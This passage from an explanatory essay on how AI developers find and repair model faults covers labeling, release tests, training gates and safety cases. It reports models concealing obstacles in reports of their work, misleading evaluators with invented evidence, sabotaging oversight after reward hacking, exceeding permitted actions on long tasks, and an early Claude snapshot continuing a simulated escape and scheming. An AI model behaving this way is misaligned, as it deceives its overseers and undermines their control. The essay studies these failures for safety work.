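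The fault was hard to correct partly because OpenAI also wanted the model to be more persistent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may keep going when it should have stopped to ask. Training against this excess persistence risks bringing back the laziness, so the developer has to retest for both faults after each repair.

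Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. In the list above, this corresponds to repeating part of post-training and keeping the pretraining.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), 50 days after the company shelved the model's predecessor. The interval is a poor measure of how long the repair took, because some of those days went to containing models during training and others may have gone to work on other features. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off the systems' internet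 access.

The new model had problems with honesty too. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This is similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved version.

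OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to manipulate into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted what they refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes tests of a repair less reliable.

### Does delay always raise the price?

Software engineers have long taught that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. A mistake in one sentence of the requirements can spread to hundreds of lines of code and to their tests and manuals. A well-known chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, shows the cost of a fix in large projects rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches its customers.

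Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the sources of the claim that faults are harder to fix the later they are found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). Most citations led back to Boehm's book or related works. One later paper listed nine studies in support, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and several of the others were invented examples. Even so, the claim was among the most widely believed by the engineers and researchers they surveyed.

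They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect entered the software, when they removed it and how long the work took. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects handled in it, so the figures include the time to find the defect, fix it and check the fix. The table gives the median time per defect at the earliest and latest points with at least 30 examples.

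| Phase in which the defect entered | Earliest removal | Latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes (system test) |
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

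Only the threefold rise for planning defects was statistically significant, but fix times varied so much between defects that smaller effects could have gone undetected. The slowest tenth of fixes for requirements defects took more than 42 minutes each at the first review and more than 126 minutes each in system testing, which is still only a threefold increase.

All the projects in the study used the same development method, the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work and each other's before testing. The institute that developed and promoted the method employed two of the four researchers. The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. The most important limit is that the data stop before delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had reported that defects in large projects cost more than a hundred times as much to fix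 after delivery as early on, but Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the data to check this. Their results are evidence against a universal rule that defects cost more to fix the later they are found, but they don't show what happens after release.

Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer who finds a wrong line of code can edit it, however old it is, but a language model has no single line that produces its flattery. The developer must change the behavior through training or cover it with a prompt or filter, and the cost depends mainly on how much training has to be repeated.

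Costs therefore tend to rise in steps. The cost of a bad guideline grows with every label, jumps when the developer trains on the labels, and jumps again if retraining delays a launch. Time alone adds little between these points, so a fault that has been in service for six weeks may take no more work to remove than one that has been there for six days.

This changes if the developer builds on the faulty model before correcting it. OpenAI's goblins became harder to remove because they had entered the training data for GPT-5.5, much as a mistaken requirement spreads into code. The more a developer trains new models on the output of old ones, the more likely the traditional rule is to hold.

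Waiting can even be cheaper for the developer. If it already plans to train a new model next month, it can correct the reward or the labels for that run at almost no extra cost, whereas a separate run to repair the current model needs its own computation and tests. But waiting leaves users with the fault for longer. That was reasonable with goblins. With flattery, some people who used ChatGPT in the months after the GPT-4o rollback came to serious harm, which a developer's record of repair time would not include.

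## Which faults each kind of judgment can find and repair

The person who finds a fault in a model often can't repair it. A tester may need only an hour to show that a model flatters users, but he can't change the model. A labeler can help train the model not to flatter users, but only if some of the responses she compares contain flattery.

Some repairs only improve the model's results on the test that exposed the fault. A lasting repair also prevents the fault when users write prompts unlike those in the test, and after the developer trains the model for another purpose.

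### Tone and guidelines

Labelers are at their best with bad style or tone. Excessive praise is visible in a single response, a labeler needs no special knowledge to dislike it, and the developer can train on her choice directly. But a comparison is most informative about a habit when one response shows it and the other doesn't. If a share *f* of responses show the habit, and the two responses in a pair are independent, the share of pairs that differ in this way is

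*2f(1 − f)*

If half of a model's responses flatter the user, half of the pairs that labelers compare will contain one flattering response and one frank one. If 98% flatter, fewer than 4% of pairs will, and labelers will spend most of their time choosing between two flattering responses. The developer would then do better to have people write frank responses for supervised training.

Labelers also can't tell how common a habit is. OpenAI, for example, recognized its model's goblin habit only by counting how often it appeared. If release testers know which habit to look for, they can make such a count before launch and compare it with the previous version's. Otherwise, they depend on long conversations with the model, like OpenAI's vibe checks.

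A wrong guideline is much harder for labelers to find because their job is to follow it. If the guidelines tell them to prefer the more encouraging response, a labeler who rewards flattery is doing good work by the developer's standard. Her colleagues will probably agree, so the usual quality checks won't detect the problem. Release testers who work from the same guideline will approve the model too. Anthropic avoided this in 2022 by giving the people who compared snapshots a newer instruction than the labelers had.

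Someone who doesn't work from the guideline, such as a user or an outside expert, is more likely to discover a fault in it. Labelers can help if the developer gives them a way to object to an instruction. To repair the fault, the developer has to rewrite the guideline, correct the affected labels and train the model again.

### Flawed rewards and combined changes

Even with a good guideline and accurate labels, training can go wrong if the reward is flawed. A new round of labels on the current policy's responses can expose and correct a reward model's mistakes, though sometimes too late to help a policy that has already exploited them, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. If an engineer wrote the reward as a rule, new labels don't help, and somebody has to change the rule, as Cursor's staff did for Composer.

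A flawed reward for one task can also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had learned to cheat on programming problems (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). These models passed the study's main test of malicious behavior, but they deceived users more, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight. The researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded bad advice in a single field, such as health or law. For several of these fields, the training led the model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A developer that collects labels only on the task it is training would miss this damage, but a release test can cover many subjects.

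Some faults appear only when a developer combines several changes to a model, as OpenAI suspected had happened with the flattering GPT-4o. People who label responses from a model with only one of the changes can't see such a fault. Release testers can, and so can labelers if the developer gives them responses from the combined model. New labels on those responses may then reduce the flattery even if nobody knows which changes caused it. The developer still has to find the cause to keep the same combination from producing flattery in the next model.

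### A failure in one of 10,000 responses

Some faults are so rare that a labeler may never see them. If a model fails in a share *p* of its responses, the chance that *n* random responses include at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Finding at least one failure with 95% probability takes about 3/*p* random samples, where *p* is the failure rate. For a failure in one of 10,000 responses, that is about 30,000 samples, assuming the reader recognizes it. If she overlooks half of all failures, she needs about 60,000.

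A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, the dataset would contain two examples on average, and there is a 14% chance that it would contain none. Two examples would give the developer very little to train on. To collect 100 by random sampling, the developer would need about a million responses. A service that produces ten million responses a day would still expose users to about 1,000 failures daily.

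A targeted test makes rare failures much easier to find. A model might fail only when users ask about combining two particular medicines. If one conversation in 1,000 is about this, and the model gets one in ten of those wrong, the overall failure rate is still one in 10,000. But a tester who asks only about combining the two medicines has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 29 responses. With 1,000 such responses, the tester would collect about 100 failures, which engineers could use to build training examples and check the repair.

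The tester first has to think of asking about medicines, and automated searches can help. In March 2026, Anthropic published *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, which describes a search for kinds of user queries that reliably make a model violate its intended character. Because such a search seeks out bad cases, its failure rate is a poor guide to how often users will encounter failures. To work that out, the developer also has to estimate how often users send such queries.

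Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a badly behaved model can look harmless if testers don't use the right prompts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model questions unrelated to cooking and collected 100 answers to each. None of the answers was malicious when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was also zero for a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip. The training data contained no malicious advice about money or boredom, so even a tester who had read the recipes would have had little reason to ask these questions.

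### Long tasks and dangerous capabilities

A typical label covers one response, but an assistant that works on a task for hours may take hundreds of steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going beyond what the user allowed, a task with 200 steps will go wrong 18% of the time:

*1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18*

To have a 95% chance of seeing such a step, a person would have to check about 3,000 steps, or 15 complete tasks. Complete tasks are easier to check than separate steps because a tester can often look at the result, such as whether the right files still exist, without reading all 200 steps. The tester can also catch faults that appear only late in a task. But such tests are slow, because 15 tasks of ten hours each take 150 hours to run unless the developer runs them in parallel.

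Developers have also missed serious faults of this kind. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents showed the company what to test for, and it has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, but found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It suspects that changes to its training environments explain the decrease, so training may have been reducing the fault before the company had a test that could measure it.

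Labels are a poor way to find dangerous capabilities. If a user asks for help growing a dangerous virus and the model refuses, a labeler can mark the refusal as good, but she can't tell whether the model could have helped. To find out, a tester has to try to get the model to help by switching off safeguards, giving it tools or letting an expert work with it for days. If he fails, the model may still have the ability, because he may not have found the right method.

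Labels can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, cite evidence that later training on harmless data can erode those refusals. When testers find a dangerous capability, the developer's quickest responses are to add safeguards or restrict who can use the model. To keep the knowledge out of the model, the developer would have to remove it from the pretraining data, long before release testing begins.

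### Errors that labelers and testers share

Release tests add little protection if the testers miss the same errors as the labelers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make those errors harder to see. They trained models with about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

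The researchers then asked people to judge responses to 250 questions from each task, without telling them whether each came from before or after the reinforcement learning. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question, too little time to read the passage closely. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own checks. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

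| Task and source of the reward | Change in responses approved | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, preferences of chat users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments on the same kind of task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simulated human checks | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

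The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but people approved more of them. In the second reading experiment, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. In the programming task, the reward was based on passing the two easiest available checks, since evaluators in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple ones. The programming result therefore shows what happens when a model learns to satisfy an imitation of hurried human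 checking.

One group of people supplied the judgments that trained the models, and another group tested them. In the first reading experiment, the reward model had learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The evaluators had never seen those comparisons, but the arguments that the reward model scored highly also convinced them. Wen and colleagues explain that people short of time rely on shortcuts and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Testers who take the same shortcuts as the labelers will make the same errors, even if they work for another company.

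In the programming study, evaluators also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them was a poor guide to whether they were right. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the correlation between an evaluator's verdict and whether the program worked was only 0.49.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second check. If a labeler approves 41% of wrong answers and a tester's errors are independent of hers, both will approve

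*0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17*

or 17% of them. If the tester makes exactly the same errors, 41% still get through. A test that compares approval rates can even lead the developer to the wrong decision. In all three experiments, a developer using this test would have seen a clear improvement in a model that was hardly more accurate.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on human feedback, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the ratings themselves. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, identical content received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. The order in which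 people see responses can distort their ratings. The paper points out that developers also use human ratings to build benchmarks and decide on deployment. It suggests asking people to rate the same items twice to find those on which they have no stable opinion.

Release testers can avoid the labelers' errors if they have more time, better tools or a reliable answer key. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were right because three to five people had worked on each reading question without a time limit, and because each programming problem came with 34 thorough checks on average. If each such judgment took an hour, 250 hours of work would measure accuracy to within about six percentage points, while producing 50,000 labels with the same care would take 50,000 hours. Slow expert judgment is therefore better used in testing, because a developer needs far fewer judgments to measure a fault than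 to train it away. A developer that also tests with quick ratings loses this advantage.

After finding the errors, the developer still needs training examples verified by experts or automatic checks to repair them, because another batch of labels from hurried people would reward the same persuasive mistakes. It can often check programs and mathematics automatically, but usually not history essays, so for those it may have to accept a smaller dataset verified by experts.

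Methods that look inside a model could provide a more independent check, but results so far are mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on their own models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that increased when only 5% of a model's fine-tuning data was bad, while behavioral tests still found nothing. But they had identified the pattern by studying models already known to misbehave, so they don't know how well their method would work on a fault that nobody has seen before.

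### Repairs to finished models

Once people have identified a fault, a short training run can sometimes remove most of it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some of 44 questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After they trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to the 44 questions were malicious. When they used correct health advice instead of secure code, the figure was 0.5%. In the paper's summary, they say a few hundred examples are needed.

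These numbers are test scores from immediately after the repair. On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviors decreased, but some had not returned to normal when training ended. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the malicious answers disappeared more completely than the fault that had caused them. The task was also unusually easy, because GPT-4o had behaved well shortly before and only had to recover its old behavior. Wang and colleagues claim success only for this type of misbehavior.

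Dubiński and colleagues tested the same kind of repair with more demanding questions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard tests. But when asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the insecure code they had been trained on, the models gave malicious answers again.

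In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the good and bad examples in one dataset, 20% of which was insecure code. With an instruction to answer in code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were malicious. Without it, the rates were below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers consider such repairs worthwhile because they often remove the behavior from ordinary use and make it less common even when a prompt resembles the bad data. But a fault that remains can be harder to find, so a developer that repeats only its original test may think it is gone.

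AI systems can now do much of the repair work. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and vulnerability to certain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A larger study followed in August from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten faults, including flattery, deception and the invention of facts. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and used the results to choose what to try next, for up to 48 hours. They worked to increase the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

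*gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)*

Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the results, so a method that failed on one benchmark scored zero overall. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single test.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, whereas human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of many attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing the results.

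Flattery was harder to reduce. In a side experiment that removed parts of the system to see which mattered, two runs that kept those parts closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. The repairs also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's check for lost ability didn't reject these methods because its tests were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

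Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset had about 2,400 examples, and the checkpoint trained on it scored 65% on a test of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to choose among its attempts, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

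The study provides good evidence that late repairs can work on prompts unlike those used to develop them. The researchers didn't check whether the gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the study doesn't show that the repairs last. The agents also needed benchmarks before they could start. Chen and colleagues list rare faults, unknown faults, and faults that appear only during days of work as unsolved problems. If repair becomes cheap and automatic, human judgment will matter most in finding such faults and building tests for them.

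### Starting earlier

Some researchers have tried to prevent faults during pretraining instead of repairing them later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Software scored each sentence for faults such as insults or personal information, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model could learn from all the text, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker.

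They compared this method with ordinary pretraining that switched to the same feedback for the last half or tenth of the text. The table shows how many items of personal information the models produced per 10,000 characters.

| When the model received feedback | Personal information |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 13 |
| Last half | 18 |
| Last tenth | 23 |

Early feedback also made the model harder to attack. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to extract as much personal information from this model as it got in one round from a model given feedback late. But the models given late feedback also received less of it, so the experiment can't show whether timing or quantity made the difference. Korbak and colleagues also didn't test whether the good behavior survived later training. They found that models given early feedback scored better on tests, including under attack, but software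 rather than people did the scoring.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did include later training in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added made-up articles, stories and other documents about AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations. These documents were equal to about 1% of the data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one harmful. The model without the extra documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model with them 9%. On questions the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

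Both models then received the same post-training, with over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model without the documents chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model with them 9%, so the difference survived post-training. But this was a multiple-choice test, and a model may act differently during a long task.

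The study also found that most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. This suggests that a developer could resume from a late checkpoint and try several sets of documents without repeating all of pretraining.

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety material at the start, after 20% or after 60% of the training. The material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of polite refusals. The models saw only safe text until the material was introduced, and one additional model saw only safe text throughout. The researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after post-training, and after further training on school mathematics.

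With ordinary text generation, the models that first received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before the mathematics training, and the 20% start gave the best results after it. The model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, possibly because it had never learned to recognize harmful requests. With a search that discards text the model associates with harm, introducing the safety material at the start of training worked best. The mathematics training tested whether safety lasted, but only through one short round of harmless training. Models that started earlier also received more safety material, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing seems to have had its own effect.

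Others have tried midtraining, which adds such documents between pretraining and post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence so far mixed. One study it reviews found that the effects persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when the developer trained the models to reason, and the models didn't clearly improve on realistic tests.

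These results show that two models with similar post-training can behave differently because of what they learned earlier. They don't show that late repair is useless or that early training is permanent. The early studies used much smaller models than today's leading ones, and none compared the same fault, amount of data and later training at every stage. A developer that finds a fault in a finished model should try a short repair first, test it with prompts that resemble the bad data, and test it again after the next round of training. If the fault returns, the developer can correct the earlier data for its next model. Early training can't help with a fault that nobody expected, so the developer still depends on people to find it in a finished model.

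### The faults side by side

The last column lists repairs for developers who want to change the behavior itself and not just cover it with a prompt or a filter. Removing a dangerous capability is often impractical, so the table lists safeguards for those capabilities instead.

| Fault | What labelers can find | What release testers can find | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad style or tone | obvious cases, if the responses in a pair differ | how common a habit is, if they count it | new labels or written examples |
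| Wrong guideline | little, unless they can object to it | the fault, if they judge by another standard | a new guideline, corrected labels and retraining |
| Flawed reward | bad responses, if these come from the current policy | damage that the reward doesn't measure | new labels for a reward model, or a new rule for a written reward |
| Rare failures | few or none | many, once they know which prompts to try | training on examples from the targeted test |
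| Effects of combined changes | the effects, if they label responses from the combined model | the effects, but usually not the cause | new labels, or removal of the change responsible |
| Behavior over long tasks | little, if they judge single responses | bad results of complete tasks, but slowly | training on complete tasks |
| Dangerous capabilities | whether the model refuses | what the model can do, if they draw it out | refusal training, safeguards or restricted access, though the knowledge remains |
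| Errors people cannot see | little when they are short of time | the errors, if they have more time, better tools or an answer key | training on verified answers |

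## Testing during training, and using the results

A developer can look for these faults before the model is finished by testing checkpoints during training and letting the run continue only if they pass. Such a test is a gate. At a gate, as in a release test, people judge a trained model rather than single responses, but a developer that finds a fault at a gate has less training to repeat.

### How many gates to place

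Suppose a training run costs *R*, and the developer places *K* gates at equal intervals, with the last one at the end. Each gate costs *e*. There is a probability *p* that one fault, such as flattery, enters the model somewhere along the way. The next gate catches it, and the developer removes the cause and repeats the training since the previous gate, at a cost of *R*/*K*. On average, the gates and the repeated training then add

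*pR/K + Ke*

to the cost of the run. With more gates the developer has less to repeat, but it pays for every gate even if the model has no fault. Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives the cheapest number:

*−pR/K² + e = 0, so K = √(pR/e)*

A run of 100,000 GPU-hours would be a little smaller than the one that produced Olmo 3.1. If each gate in such a run uses 500 GPU-hours and the chance of a fault is 20%, the formula gives √40, or about 6.3.

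| Gates | Repeated training, on average | Tests | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (final test only) | 20,000 | 500 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 6 | 3,333 | 3,000 | 6,333 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 20,500 |

Six gates cost less than a third as much as one final test. The total cost hardly changes between four and ten gates, so a rough guess at *p* is enough. With 40 gates, the developer spends as much on testing as it would have lost by waiting until the end.

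Going from *K* gates to *K* + 1 is worthwhile if

*pR / (K(K + 1)) > e*

A second gate halfway through the run must therefore use less compute than half of *pR*. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, so with the same *p* and *e* a second gate would only break even. For a corrective run of one GPU-hour, the developer should test only at the end.

Human judgment makes gates more expensive. Suppose someone paid $100 an hour also spends 20 hours reading the model's responses at each gate. At $2 per GPU-hour, that adds the equivalent of 1,000 GPU-hours, bringing the cost of each gate to 1,500 and reducing the best number of gates from six to four. A search like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6's safeguards, which took 700,000 GPU-hours, would never be worth its cost as a gate in this run. Developers therefore have reason to use cheap tests during training and save the expensive ones for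 the release candidate.

The European Union's code of practice divides the work in a similar way. Companies that sign it commit to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at chosen points throughout a model's life, and they can define those points by training computation or stage of development. They also commit to a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet EU and California rules. The framework's risk process covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

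### Where the formula is too optimistic

The most important assumption is that the next gate always catches the fault. Suppose each gate catches it only half the time, independently of the others. A fault that enters early then faces six gates, and one that enters near the end faces only one. On average,

*(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64) / 6 ≈ 0.16*

or 16% of faults pass every gate, compared with 50% for a single final test. So several gates can make up for an unreliable test, but only if its errors are independent. A test that never touches on flattery will miss it every time, so running OpenAI's tests of April 2025 at 40 checkpoints would probably not have exposed the problem in GPT-4o.

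Unreliable tests also make it harder to know which checkpoint to resume training from. If a model fails at the fourth gate, the fault may already have been present at the second, so the developer has to retest the older checkpoints first. False alarms create extra work too. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of six gates, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one, and engineers will then search for a fault that doesn't exist.

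The formula also assumes that the developer knows what to change before repeating the training. If the developer doesn't know, the second attempt will probably reproduce the fault. The formula leaves out the cost of finding out what to change, which can take longer than the repair, as it did with OpenAI's goblins.

Testing also delays training if the run pauses for the results. With six tests of three days each, a 21-day run takes 39 days. The developer can continue training during the tests, but then loses up to three more days of work if the model fails. In the example, three days is a seventh of the run, or about 14,300 GPU-hours. Since the chance of a fault is 20%, the average loss is at most 2,900 GPU-hours, which is usually less than the GPU-hours lost by leaving the processors idle.

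Evenly spaced tests suit faults that are equally likely to enter at any time, but for dangerous capabilities, companies have tied their tests to how much more capable the model has become. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training compute (computation adjusted for more efficient training methods) doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave a wider interval for comprehensive tests, either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

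As compute grows a hundredfold, the doubling rule triggers six tests and the fourfold rule triggers three. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* favors the doubling rule, citing in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might therefore change the risks within a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests. These tests are meant to detect a dangerous ability soon after it appears. Repeating the last stretch of training wouldn't remove the ability, because it usually comes from the training that makes the model useful.

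### A dataset left out of Claude Opus 4

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic described several faults it found in early versions. It tested multiple snapshots, some with its usual safety training and some without, and generally repeated all its catastrophic-risk tests on each. Its misuse specialists also tested the model throughout fine-tuning and passed their findings to the team training it. When an early version gave overly detailed answers to some questions about children before the user's purpose was clear, the two teams improved the behavior in later snapshots.

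The most worrying fault was that early snapshots followed harmful system prompts. When prompted to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, they would try to buy stolen identities or look for nuclear material. In another test, they were prompted to help sell sham medical products through a health app, and they complied almost every time.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and it restored the dataset during training. It doesn't believe the omission was the only cause, and it had to change its methods in several other ways before the model behaved about as cautiously as earlier Claude models. A release test would have revealed the same behavior, but Anthropic would have had to make all these changes to a finished model, perhaps with the launch already scheduled.

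The assessment took little human time compared with a labeling project. In one part of it, Anthropic's staff read transcripts from several snapshots for at least 20 hours. In 20 hours, a labeler working at one minute per comparison would produce 1,200 labels, which would not reveal a missing dataset.

Other faults came to light too late. In a simulation that began after Claude Opus 4 had copied itself out of Anthropic's control, the model generally continued the escape. Ordinary training had hardly penalized this behavior, and Anthropic added examples to counter it only very late, so the final model largely kept it. The company didn't see an immediate threat because it trusted its security and the model rarely started such an attempt on its own.

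A result from an early snapshot can also be a poor guide to the released model. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot for Anthropic and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even internally. The snapshot still had the problem with harmful system prompts, which probably explains much of the result. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the behavior was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models. That conclusion may be right, but Apollo's independent check covers only the early snapshot.

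### Safety cases for training

At an ordinary gate, training continues unless a tester finds something wrong. Some safety-critical industries instead require developers to show that a system is safe by producing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 28, 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed something similar for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

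According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also call for developers to review training data with AI agents and by hand, and to adjust graders to penalize models that exploit flaws in their test environments. These reviews happen before a fault reaches the model, so they could catch a bad guideline or a missing dataset more cheaply than any test of a checkpoint. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning.

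OpenAI also wants several senior people to review each case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology news site. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or to grade another model, so it can undo the effects. Tracing outputs this way might have helped OpenAI find the goblins before they reached the data for GPT-5.5.

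Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full list would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count an attempt at harmful behavior as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. This is a sensible addition for a developer trying to correct its model, because a blocked attempt shows the same fault as a successful one.

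In August 2026 OpenAI paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. A small run works as a gate before the large one. In the 100,000-hour example, a 2,000 GPU-hour trial run that exposed half of all faults would save 10,000 hours on average if the developer otherwise tested only at the end. If the developer already had six gates, the trial would save only about 1,700 hours, less than it used.

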